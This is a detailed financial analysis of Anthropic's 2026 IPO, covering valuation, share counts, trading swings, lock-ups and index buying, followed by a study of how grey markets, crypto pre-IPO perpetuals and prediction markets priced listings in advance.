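Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new money (Fortune, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares fell below the offering price on their fourth day of trading, but by December 3 they were 46% above it. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly between May and November, so much of the increase in value might have happened without a listing.

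### From hopes of $2 trillion to an offer price of $83

Over the summer, investors expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 a share* (Dina, 2026). The case for $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion was reportedly based on the revenue Anthropic might have in 2028 and on a comparison with SpaceX and two highly valued software companies, Cloudflare and Palantir.

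A valuation based on 2028 revenue is very sensitive to its assumptions. If Anthropic's revenue reaches $200 billion that year and its shares trade at 12 times sales, the company would be worth $2.4 trillion in 2028. It would be worth $1.9 trillion now if investors want a return of 12% a year over the two years until then. With revenue of $150 billion and a multiple of 10, it would be worth only $1.2 trillion now. Even $150 billion is more than double the annualized revenue Anthropic had reached by the third quarter of 2026.

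The choice of peers also favored a high valuation. Cloudflare and Palantir can serve another customer at little extra cost, but Anthropic has to pay for computing power whenever someone uses Claude, so a dollar of its revenue should be worth less at the same growth rate. In late November, SpaceX traded at about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a multiple that would value Anthropic at about $2 trillion. But SpaceX's share price had swung widely since June, and part of its revenue came from Anthropic.

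Some investors thought the price was too high, even though it was lower than had been hoped for in the summer. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, who found the valuation "too rich" given the unknowns about competition and the size of the market. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or immediately after it. The wider market had also fallen, with the Nasdaq-100 down 13% since early October by the day of pricing.

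Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26 without a price. On November 9 a representative emailed bankers terms of about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80, then withdrew them as incorrect, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). In its filing the next day, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78.

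By the following Sunday, investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. In response, Anthropic increased the offering by 19%, to 980 million shares, and on November 18 set the price at $83, modestly above the range. Facebook had also increased both the size and price of its offering in 2012. Anthropic could probably have charged more per share if it had sold only the original 825 million, so the modest price increase does not fully reflect the demand.

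### The business behind the price

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the quarterly increase also fell in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

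Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power. One quarter isn't enough to tell whether this was a temporary shortage or a lasting cost, which matters a great deal because investors value the company on its future margins.

Anthropic's net loss was large because its shares had become more valuable, so it is not evidence that the business was failing. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, puts the loss from January to September at $104 billion and attributes much of it to a single exceptional charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traces the loss of about $80 billion in the first half to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $1 billion note can be exchanged for shares that triple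 in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion and has to record a $2 billion loss, although no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are a more serious risk. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, puts the non-cancellable portion at $498 billion, or 7.3 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Lee estimates the total at $657 billion, Mowshowitz at about $800 billion, and Rijo, using the amended filing, at $895.4 billion. On any of these estimates, revenue has to keep growing for years to cover the commitments, which makes the share price sensitive to small changes in the expected growth rate.

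Public shareholders' lack of control was another possible reason for a discount. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) listed founder control and the role of the company's independent trust among the main unknowns. Anthropic's registration statement shows that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and that the trust can elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore cannot replace the management. Since investors knew this before they placed their orders, the offer price should already have included any discount for it.

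### Thirteen billion shares or eighteen billion

After the offering, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion issued shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $83 each, these shares were worth $1.11 trillion. The usual valuation of $1.49 trillion is fully diluted and implies about 18 billion shares.

The November 10 filing accounts for much of the gap. It lists 1.77 billion shares that staff could buy with options and 1.07 billion they could receive as stock awards, bringing the total to 16.2 billion. Shares owed to holders of convertible notes and shares reserved for future awards may make up the rest.

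The same difference explains the conflicting valuations reported for the price range. Bot Mutiny calculated $916 billion to $1.02 trillion from issued shares, and $1.12 trillion to $1.24 trillion with options and awards included. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave about $1.3 trillion, which fits the widest count at the middle of the range. Counting only issued shares, the valuation at the middle of the range was $968 billion. A reader who compared that with May's $965 billion would have wrongly concluded that the valuation had not changed.

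A proper comparison with May excludes the money from new shareholders. Anthropic received about $105 billion for the new shares in its main offering and a private sale to business partners. Subtracting this from $1.49 trillion leaves $1.385 trillion for the existing shares, 43% more than in May. The May valuation therefore corresponds to about $58 a share. This estimate is too low if the 18 billion shares include some that the May valuation left out. Using the 16.2 billion shares instead gives a May price of about $65 and a rise of 27%.

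Anthropic's revenue grew about as much as its share price, rising 45% from a run rate of $47 billion in late May to an annualized $68 billion in the third quarter. Private investors had paid about 20 times run-rate revenue, and IPO buyers paid about 22 times on the fully diluted value. Relative to revenue per share, the two prices were roughly the same, so the growth of the business can explain almost all of the increase up to the offer price. The two revenue figures are not strictly comparable, because the run rate was current in late May, whereas the third quarter had ended seven weeks before Anthropic set the offer price. If revenue had risen further by then, IPO buyers paid a lower multiple than private investors had.

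The multiple of past revenue was much higher. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic falls below its $83 IPO price*, cites a Reuters estimate of roughly 40 times sales over the previous twelve months, at a price close to the offer. The multiple would be about 30 if only issued shares were counted. Ritter found very few large companies that had listed above 40 times sales, and most of them later trailed the market. Whether Anthropic belongs in that group depends on which share count is used.

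### What Anthropic sold

The main offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The underwriters also exercised their entire greenshoe option on another 147 million, which brought the public offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. SpaceX's offering raised $86.25 billion, including its greenshoe. All of Anthropic's shares in the offering were new except 23.6 million, which the seven founders sold for about $2 billion in total.

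At the same time, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These purchases are weak evidence that $83 was a fair price, because most of the buyers make or rent out the computing equipment that AI developers need and benefit when Anthropic has more money to spend on it.

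Anthropic's underwriters had used the full greenshoe by November 20, taking all 147 million shares from the company. When the price dropped below $83 on November 24, they no longer needed to buy those shares on the exchange, unless they had sold even more than the option covered. Facebook's underwriters were buying at the offer price on its first day of trading, so Anthropic's prices around $83 are probably a better measure of demand than Facebook's first close.

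### Two weeks of trading

The shares opened on November 19 at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They reached about $115 and closed at $97.17. The table compares each price with the estimated May price of $58 a share and with the offer price.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Basic value | Fully diluted value | Compared with May | Compared with the offer price |
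|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 18, offer price | $83 | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion | +43% | |
| Nov. 19, opening price | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion | +92% | +34% |
| Nov. 19, first close | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion | +68% | +17% |
| Nov. 20, close | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion | $1.59 trillion | +52% | +6% |
| Week of Nov. 23, lowest price | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion | +27% | −11% |
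| Nov. 25, close | $82.79 | $1.11 trillion | $1.49 trillion | +43% | 0% |
| Nov. 27, close | $91.88 | $1.23 trillion | $1.65 trillion | +58% | +11% |
| Nov. 30, close | $106.45 | $1.42 trillion | $1.92 trillion | +84% | +28% |
| Dec. 2, close | $111.78 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion | +93% | +35% |
| Dec. 3, close | about $121 | $1.62 trillion | $2.18 trillion | +109% | +46% |

The basic value at the opening price and the fully diluted value at the offer price are both $1.49 trillion, so a report of that figure could refer to either of two share prices 34% apart.

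The price first fell below $83 on Tuesday, November 24. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) describes a drop below $76 that day. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives $73.85 as the week's low. At that low, the shares were still 27% above their estimated May price on the wider share count and 13% above it on the narrower one. Someone who had bought at the opening price and sold at the low would have lost 34%.

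The shares recovered just as fast, rising 11% on November 27, almost 16% on November 30 and 8.3% on December 3, when they closed at a record. On the morning of December 4 they reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

The closing prices imply typical daily moves of nearly 8%, or annualized volatility of about 120%. That is twice the volatility in the model used earlier to test the claim that large listings always lose a third. If swings of that size continued, a move of 17% in either direction within a week would be ordinary. The measured return therefore depends heavily on the date chosen. The shares showed no gain over the offer price on November 25 and a gain of almost 50% eight days later.

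Analysts' early targets were little help in predicting these prices. Before trading started, five analysts with buy ratings had an average target of about $116, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. The highest target was $150. The shares traded more than a third below the average target within a week and above it by December 3.

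### Returns compared with the market

Major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, so they were lower than in late May, when Anthropic raised its last private round. A rising market therefore cannot explain the increase in Anthropic's share price over those months.

| Period | Anthropic | Market | Market-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| May round to first close | +68% | down | more than +68 points |
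| Offer price to first close | +17% | down | more than +17 points |
| First close to Nov. 25 | −14.8% | Dow up | worse than −14.8 points |
| Nov. 27 | +11.0% | S&P 500 +1.6% | +9.4 points |
| Nov. 30 | +15.9% | S&P 500 +0.6% | +15.2 points |

The index returns for the last two days come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

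The third row is the most surprising, since many reports linked Anthropic's fall to a market sell-off. By December 1, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had risen for seven trading days in a row, according to a headline published with 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). That run began on November 20, the day after the debut, and included every day of Anthropic's slide. The market as a whole therefore did not cause Anthropic's fall, but AI shares may still have fallen while investors bought others, since the Dow contains fewer AI companies than the Nasdaq indexes do.

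### Shares that holders could sell

The 1.127 billion shares in the public offering were 8.4% of all issued shares. Lee's figure of 8.6% uses the slightly lower share count from the earlier filing. Directors, officers and staff other than the founders could also sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, at most 315 million shares in total. If they had all sold the full 10%, the public would have held 28% more shares than from the offering alone. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but nobody outside the company and its brokers knows how many of those shares insiders sold.

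The prospectus then releases shares in stages:

| Date | Newly tradable shares | Total tradable |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 19, 2026 | 1.127 billion sold, plus up to 315 million | 1.44 billion |
| Dec. 15, 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| Jan. 5, 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| Jan. 19, 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| Feb. 2, 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| After full-year results | 1.7 billion | about 4.5 billion |

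These are MarketWatch's figures. Lee warns that sources disagree about the date of the fourth release after the first day. More shares follow about every two weeks after each set of results until all of them can be traded.

Michael Kramer argued in MarketWatch the day after the debut that this supply could push the price down over the next year. The first release is fairly small, though at $121 a share it could still bring $37 billion of stock to the market. The release after the full-year results is larger than the whole public offering. SpaceX's experience suggests that such releases need not lower the price when investors have known the dates for months, but Anthropic had not reached its first release by early December.

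### Index funds

MSCI scheduled Anthropic's entry into its global indexes for the close of trading on November 30, the stock's seventh trading day. Dina reported the plan on November 24, along with an estimate by Intropic that index-tracking funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. That is roughly 300 million shares, about as many as will come out of lock-up on December 15.

The shares rose 29% over the two trading days that ended with the MSCI entry. So few shares were available that buying by the funds, and by traders anticipating it, could have raised the price a lot. The Nasdaq Composite gained only 3.8% over the same two days, so even a share twice as sensitive to market news would have risen about 8%.

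But the date was public before the low, so investors could have bought ahead of the funds at $76, and many evidently did not. The shares rose another 14% in the three days after the funds had finished buying, when they should have fallen if the buying had lifted the price only briefly.

Expectations of further index buying may have contributed to the rebound. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that the entry could push the shares higher. The entry was predictable, however, because Anthropic was far above Nasdaq's threshold for fast entry from its first trade. Index funds plausibly caused part of the rebound, but three more days of gains are too few to separate their effect from that of a general return of confidence.

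### Explanations for the fall

Commentators attributed the drop from $111.50 to below $76 mainly to an opening price that was too high, selling by insiders, a wider sell-off, and doubts about Anthropic's growth and margins.

The high opening price best explains the first afternoon's fall. The shares lost 13% between the opening auction and the close, before any further news about the company. The Nasdaq Composite reversed a 1.5% morning gain that day, which may have contributed, but its move was much smaller. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that the IPO, like most, had "probably" come in overpriced. The high opening price does not explain the fall below $83, because large investors had agreed to pay that much after studying the company for weeks. The shares had also closed above the $111.50 opening price by December 2, nine trading days into the listing, so other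 investors were willing to pay slightly more.

Insider selling could have added to the first day's decline, since staff became free to sell that morning, but it explains the later movements less well. No more locked shares became available for sale between November 20 and December 3, so the lock-up terms were the same during the fall and the recovery. Some staff may have waited a few days before selling, and other investors may have sold ahead of the December 15 release. But the shares set records in early December, when that release was closer than it had been on November 24.

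The small float probably made the swings larger in both directions, as Ritter suggested for SpaceX.

The sell-off in AI shares explains only part of Anthropic's fall. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, links the decline to worries about AI valuations and infrastructure spending. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) also treated the slide as reflecting investors' doubts about AI shares in general. But on Monday, November 23, AI shares rallied after Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic fell about 1%. The next day, the analyst Dan Ives described investors as adding risk "to other names". Investors may have sold Anthropic to buy AI companies whose shares had become cheaper.

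Doubts about growth and margins were reasonable, but Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown, its operating loss and the size of its computing commitments were all public by November 3, more than two weeks before the shares started trading. Investors who knew these figures still ordered several times the shares on offer. The doubts help explain why Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion that investors had expected in the summer, but not why the price fell 13% on one Tuesday, or why it rose by almost half in the following six trading days without new quarterly results.

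The timing suggests that the first day's fall was due to a high opening price, and the falls on the following days to weak demand for Anthropic in particular. Inquisitr reported on November 24 that the cause of that day's drop was not immediately clear, and later events have not shown which cause was responsible.

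## Markets that price a company before it lists

Traders bet on Anthropic's share price for weeks before the shares were listed. On November 10, nine days before the listing, a derivative linked to the company traded at $98. That was 12% below the opening price but within 1% of the first closing price of $97.17. Evidence from earlier listings suggests that this accuracy was partly luck and that forecasters need more than such prices.

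### The Iowa market on Google

The Iowa Electronic Markets are small exchanges run by the University of Iowa, where people who deposit between $5 and $500 bet on elections and other events. In June 2004, seven weeks before Google listed, they opened two markets on what Google would be worth at the close of its first day of trading. Traders bet on the value of the whole company rather than the price of a share because Google had not yet disclosed how many shares it would have (Berg, Neumann and Rietz, *Searching for Google's Value*, 2005).

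In the simpler market, a contract paid one cent for every $1 billion of value, so a price of 28 cents meant a forecast of $28 billion. The other market divided the possible values into brackets, each with its own contract. One contract, for example, paid $1 if Google closed between $25 billion and $30 billion and nothing otherwise. Traders could always buy a complete set of contracts from the exchange, or sell one back, for $1. If the prices added up to more than $1, they could profit by buying a set and selling the contracts separately.

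The price of a bracket contract is roughly the probability of that outcome. Suppose traders set these prices for Northmere:

| Northmere's value at the first close | Contract price | Chance of this value or less |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 billion | $0.10 | 10% |
| $25–30 billion | $0.30 | 40% |
| $30–35 billion | $0.40 | 80% |
| Above $35 billion | $0.20 | 100% |

The prices give a 40% chance of a value below $30 billion and a 40% chance of one between $30 billion and $35 billion, so the median is a quarter of the way through the $30–35 billion bracket, at about $31.25 billion. The prices also give a 20% chance of more than $35 billion, which a single forecast would not show. Calculating an average requires an assumption about how high the top bracket reaches. Berg and colleagues assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. For each day, they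 chose the center and width that best matched that day's prices.

The rules must also state which shares count. At its first closing price of $60 a share, Northmere is worth $28.2 billion on issued shares and $33 billion fully diluted. These values fall in different brackets, so a trader who predicted the share price exactly could still lose the bet.

The bracket market's forecasts for Google changed as the company published more information:

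| Dates in 2004 | Average forecast | Google's published price range |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 to 25 | $29.0 billion | none |
| July 26 to August 8 | $33.9 billion | $108–135, or $29.3–36.6 billion |
| August 11 to 17 | $28.5 billion | the same |
| First close, August 19 | $27.2 billion (actual) | |

The last forecast before the SEC cleared Google's offering, made on August 17, valued the company at $28.3 billion, or about $104 a share. This was 4% above the first close, while the offer price was 15% below it. The forecast was also below the bottom of Google's official price range, which the company did not cut until the next day, so the traders had information that the published figures did not yet reflect.

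Google's own figures also misled traders. When the company announced its price range in July, the market's forecast of its value rose by about $5 billion, to near the middle of the range, and became less accurate.

Traders had very little money at stake. They exchanged 3,021 bracket contracts, each worth at most $1, between July 8 and August 17, and nobody earned more than $241. Berg and colleagues conclude that companies do not need to underprice their shares heavily to get information from investors, since these traders revealed theirs for almost nothing. But one famous company is limited evidence for such a general claim. Google's shares rose 8% on their second day, so the error of only 4% was partly luck.

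### Grey markets in Europe

European brokers have run a similar market, called a grey market, for many more companies. Traders agree on a price for shares that have not yet been issued, and the seller delivers the shares when they list. If the company cancels its IPO, the trades are void. Trading usually starts when the company publishes its price range and stops the day before the listing.

*Who Knows What When?* (Löffler, Panther and Theissen, 2004) compared the last grey-market quotes with the first exchange prices of 357 companies that listed in Frankfurt between 1998 and 2001. On average, the first exchange price was 0.6% above the grey-market price and 42.7% above the offer price. Errors for individual companies were much larger, with a standard deviation of 15.7%. That is close to the 13.2% standard deviation of the shares' second-day returns, so the grey market was about as accurate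 as anyone could expect for such volatile shares.

Berg and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, in which grey-market prices became unbiased only in the second half of the period when investors could place orders.

A good forecast of the first day's price can still be a bad estimate of what a company is worth. Cornelli, Goldreich and Ljungqvist (2005), in *Investor Sentiment and Pre-IPO Markets*, studied 486 listings in 12 European countries between 1995 and 2002. Three quarters were in Germany, so their sample overlaps heavily with that of Löffler and colleagues. When the grey-market price was above the middle of the company's price range, the first-day price followed it almost one for one. Below the middle, each extra euro in the grey-market price was associated with a first-day price only 56 cents higher.

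Cornelli and colleagues attribute the difference to who owns the shares. Institutions receive most of the shares in an offering. If small investors are too optimistic, institutions sell to them, and the price rises to what they will pay. If small investors are too pessimistic, institutions keep their shares, so the pessimism has little effect on the price.

Prices set by excessive optimism should fall later, and these did. Over the following year, the quarter of companies with the highest grey-market prices, relative to the middle of their price ranges, trailed the market by 18.4%, while the quarter of companies with the lowest beat it by 9.9%. Cornelli and colleagues estimate that optimism raised first-day prices by an average of 40.5% among companies whose grey-market price was above the middle of the range. This estimate is probably too high, because they treat the middle of the range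 as fair value, and banks often set their ranges low.

The argument also depends on small investors having set the grey-market price. Brokers told Cornelli and colleagues that most of their customers were small investors, and the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 9.5%, which would put off institutions. Löffler and colleagues object that banks rarely let small investors sell shares they did not own, so institutions or existing shareholders must have done much of the selling. Both accounts can be true if small investors were buying from professionals, as the theory of optimism also requires.

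Anthropic's $98 contract price was 32% above the middle of its range, compared with an average gap of 40% in the European sample. By that standard, the optimism about Anthropic was not unusual.

### How a pre-IPO perpetual works

US law does not allow grey-market trading in IPO shares. In May 2026, crypto exchanges began to offer a substitute, the pre-IPO perpetual. Traders bet on the share price and settle in cash, so nobody has to own or deliver a share.

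Suppose one trader buys 100 Northmere contracts from another at $55. Both deposit collateral with the exchange. If the price rises to $65, the exchange moves $1,000 from the seller's account to the buyer's. The number of contracts does not depend on the float, and a pessimist can sell as easily as an optimist can buy. In theory, this removes one of the main reasons a newly listed share may be overpriced.

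A perpetual has no expiry date, so for listed companies, exchanges use funding payments to keep its price close to the share price. When the contract trades above the share price, buyers pay sellers at regular intervals, which discourages buying. When it trades below, sellers pay buyers.

Before a company lists, there is no share price to compare its contract with, so exchanges build a reference price from the contract's own recent orders, according to Block Scholes' *How On-Chain Markets Have Priced Recent IPOs* (2026). Because this compares the contract's price with its own recent level, normal funding payments would penalize any quick change in traders' opinions. On the first day of trading in the Cerebras contract, the funding rate peaked at 0.0105% an hour. At normal strength it would have been 1.05% an hour, or about 25% a day.

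Trade.xyz, a platform on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, reduces funding to a hundredth of its usual strength. Binance, another crypto exchange, charges buyers a flat 0.005% every eight hours. Ved's *Hyperliquid* describes a third approach, used by the platform Ventuals, which combines the contract's own trading with information from funding rounds and secondary sales.

The expected listing is the main thing holding the price in place. Once the shares trade, the exchange switches to the real share price and restores normal funding. Anyone who expects Northmere to trade at $65 therefore has a reason to sell contracts at $75 and buy them at $55. If the company does not list by a deadline, the contracts settle at their own recent average price, so a trader who doubts the listing will happen has to guess what other traders will pay, and the company's value hardly matters.

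Contracts on companies far from listing deserve less weight because they won't soon be tested against a real share price. A contract on OpenAI implied a value of $1.27 trillion on November 10, according to CNBC figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's contract, it was not about to face that test.

### The record for Cerebras, SpaceX and Anthropic

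The table compares contract prices before the three listings with the prices that followed. For Cerebras and SpaceX, the earlier prices come from Block Scholes and Ved, and the prices on the morning of each listing come from Arrakis' *How Six Venues Priced the SpaceX IPO Before Nasdaq Did*. For Anthropic, the earlier prices come from EconoTimes, and the price on the morning of the listing comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices $83 IPO as Crypto Equity Perps Surge* (2026).

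| | Cerebras | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a week before | $200–300 | $160–170 | $98 |
| One or two days before | $280–320 | – | about $95–98 |
| Early on the morning of the listing | about $285 | $173–177 | $105 |
| Just before the open | $354.54 | about $158 | – |
| **Opening price** | $350 | $150 | $111.50 |
| **First close** | $311.07 | $160.95 | $97.17 |
| Morning price compared with opening price | −18.5% | +15% to +18% | −6% |
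| Morning price compared with first close | −8% | +7% to +10% | +8% |

The first SpaceX price is from June 8, four days before the listing. The Cerebras price just before the open is an average over the last hour, and SpaceX's is from the last minute.

Published estimates of how far the SpaceX contracts traded above the shares' opening price differ because they use prices from different times. Block Scholes found a gap of about 6% in the minute before the shares opened at 11:46 a.m. Arrakis, which followed six trading venues, found a gap of 15% to 18% using average prices from 8:30 to 9:30 that morning. Both figures are correct, since the contracts fell from about $175 to $158 between the two measurements.

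During those two hours, Nasdaq was publishing the indicative price for its opening auction, so anyone could see roughly where the shares would open and trade the contract toward that price. A contract that matches the opening price just before trading begins therefore shows mainly that its traders were watching Nasdaq. Arrakis measured earlier to avoid this problem, and Block Scholes gives the same warning about its own 6% figure.

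The accuracy of the Cerebras contract depended heavily on when its price was measured. Ved reports that it averaged $354.54 in the last hour before the open, 1.3% above the opening price, and presents this as evidence that such markets work. Khatri (2026), in *As SpaceX's listing nears, are pre-IPO perps crypto's next big market?*, gives a price of about $340 an hour before the open, an error of 3%. But early that morning the contract was 18.5% below the opening price. Most of the improvement probably came from Nasdaq's indicative price. The same change made the contract a worse guide to the first close, which was 9% above the early-morning price but 12% below the last-hour average.

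The European grey markets are a fairer test of foresight because they close the day before the listing. Results for the new contracts look no better. Arrakis also covers the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, which listed in June at an opening price of $68, and whose contract was 37% too high that morning. Across the four companies, the morning price missed the opening price by about 20% on average, and was twice too high and twice too low.

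For SpaceX and Quantinuum, the offer price was closer to the opening price than the contract price was. SpaceX's offer price was 10% below its opening price, and its contracts were priced at least 15% above it. Quantinuum's offer price of $60 was 12% below its opening price.

The contracts did better at predicting the first close, where they were closer than the offer price for all three companies in the table. But adding the long-run average first-day return of 19% to the offer price gives $161 for SpaceX and $99 for Anthropic, both within 2% of the first close and closer than the contracts were that morning. The same rule gives $220 for Cerebras, which is 29% too low, while the contract was only 8% too low. In this small sample, the contracts were most useful for showing that demand for a company was far from average.

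### Anthropic's $98

Anthropic's contract opened near $138 in late October, 42% above the eventual first close. It then traded at $110 to $120 before falling below $94 in early November, when technology shares dropped. A forecast based on the contract's price on November 10 would have been almost exactly right about the first close, but one based on its price two weeks earlier would have been far too high.

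The price also became a worse forecast of the first close as the listing approached. Between November 10 and the morning of November 19, it rose from $98 to $105, toward the opening price of $111.50. The contract may have attracted the same kind of eager buyers as the opening auction. Its traders do not seem to have fully expected the selling that followed the auction.

### How official prices move the contracts

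Like the Iowa traders, buyers of perpetuals react strongly to the prices companies publish. The SpaceX contract traded at $190 to $215 until the company announced its fixed price of $135 on June 3, then fell to around $160. In that case, the announcement brought the contract closer to the opening price.

The Cerebras contract traded at $280 to $310 until May 4, when the company published a first price range of $115 to $125 and the contract fell to about $200. The shares opened at $350 ten days later. Traders had treated a cautious first range as bad news, although banks often raise the range when demand is strong.

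Information can also flow from these markets to the banks that set the offer price. Cornelli and colleagues found that European banks set higher offer prices when grey-market prices were high, and American banks can see the price of a perpetual futures contract as easily as anyone else. The offer price and the contract price are therefore not independent estimates, and agreement between them should add less confidence than it seems to.

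An hour before Cerebras opened, its shares were trading privately at around $225 on Hiive, while the contract was at about $340. Part of this gap may be the usual discount for shares that are hard to resell, which does not apply to a cash-settled contract.

### Bets on the listing date

Contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket show how likely a company is to list by a given date, which a perpetual does not. Forecasters need this probability to allow for a delayed or cancelled IPO. *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026) reports that on April 1 prices on both markets implied a 72% to 74% chance of a SpaceX listing by the end of June. In late June, Polymarket prices implied a 74% chance that Anthropic would be trading by the end of the year and a 53% chance that OpenAI would.

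Small differences in the rules matter here too. Kalshi pays when a company confirms its IPO, for example when the SEC declares the registration effective. Polymarket pays when the shares start trading, usually one or two business days later. Yet in June, Kalshi's price implied a 60% chance of an Anthropic IPO by September 30, while Polymarket's implied 21%.

Both prices could be right only if there was a 39% chance that Anthropic would confirm its IPO by September 30 but start trading after that date. Armani attributes the gap to uncertainty about which side of the deadline the listing would fall on, but that cannot plausibly explain such a large difference between events a day or two apart. A better explanation is that hardly anyone was trading. Less than $0.5 million of Anthropic contracts had traded on the two markets combined, and the markets have separate users, so few people could profit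 from the gap and so close it.

### Thin trading and manipulation

The perpetuals attract much more money, but their prices can still depend on few orders. Traders exchanged $3.2 billion of SpaceX contracts on Arrakis's six venues before the listing. But just before the shares opened, the standing orders within half a percent of the current price were worth about $1.3 million on OKX, $150,000 on Trade.xyz and $100,000 on Binance. On most venues, a few hundred thousand dollars could therefore move the quoted price of a company worth almost $2 trillion, at least briefly.

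The Cerebras market was even thinner. When its contract was new, a $100,000 order filled at a price nearly 5% worse than the quoted price, compared with about 0.5% in the early SpaceX market.

Traders held about $422 million of open contracts on Anthropic shortly before its listing, compared with $251 million on SpaceX at the same stage, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026). The Anthropic contracts equaled only about half a percent of what investors paid for shares in the company's main offering.

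Thin trading makes manipulation cheaper. A shareholder who wanted a company to look more valuable could buy contracts to push up their price, which would then feed into the reference price. Borrowing makes the effect on the price stronger. A trader with $1,000 of collateral and $3,000 of contracts would lose the full $1,000 if the price moved a third in the wrong direction, so the exchange closes the position before then. Closing many such positions at once pushes the price further in the same direction.

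Other traders can profit by betting against a price that is clearly wrong, so manipulation should be hardest to sustain when a listing is near. Amir Hajian, a researcher at the crypto firm Keyrock, told Khatri that the risk is greater for companies that stay private for years, because their contracts may depend on reference prices based on a few secondary sales. Khatri's article describes manipulation as a danger but gives no proven case of it in these markets.

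Comparing prices across several venues can help reveal a distorted order book at one of them, but not an error that most traders share. Prices for SpaceX differed by as much as 10% between venues early in the week of the listing. By the last morning, those quoted per share were within 1.2% of each other, but they were all too high.

### Tokenized shares

Some crypto firms sell tokens that are supposed to be backed by real shares in private companies. PreStocks, for example, says its tokens are backed by investment vehicles that invest "directly or indirectly" in the private company. Block Scholes says this model is often opaque because buyers may not know who the other parties are.

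In mid-May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that sellers of such tokens might have no authority to trade the companies' shares. Anthropic treats unapproved transfers of its stock as void, so an investment vehicle that bought shares through such a transfer may own nothing, and the same may be true of the people who hold its tokens.

The price of such a token can therefore collapse while the company is becoming more valuable. A fall after a warning like Anthropic's mainly reflects doubt about who owns the shares rather than a lower estimate of the company's value. Perpetuals avoid this problem because they promise no shares, but their holders still depend on the exchange to collect from the losers and pay the winners.

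## Forecasting the value of the next AI developer to list

A forecast of a company's first close can follow the path that Northmere's shares took, starting from the last funding round and estimating each later change. In share prices, the formula is

P = P₀ × M × S × D

P₀ is the price per share in the last funding round. M is the market's movement from that round to the listing, so it is 1.05 if a broad index rises 5%. S is the company's own price change from that round to the offer, beyond the market's movement. D, the first-day move, is the first closing price divided by the offer price.

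A forecast of the whole company's value needs one more term, because the company also receives cash for its new shares. With V₀ for the last private valuation and C for that cash,

V = (V₀ × M × S + C) × D

For Anthropic, V₀ was $965 billion, the product of M and S was about 1.43, C was $105 billion and D was 1.17. The result is $1.74 trillion, close to the fully diluted value of about $1.75 trillion in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

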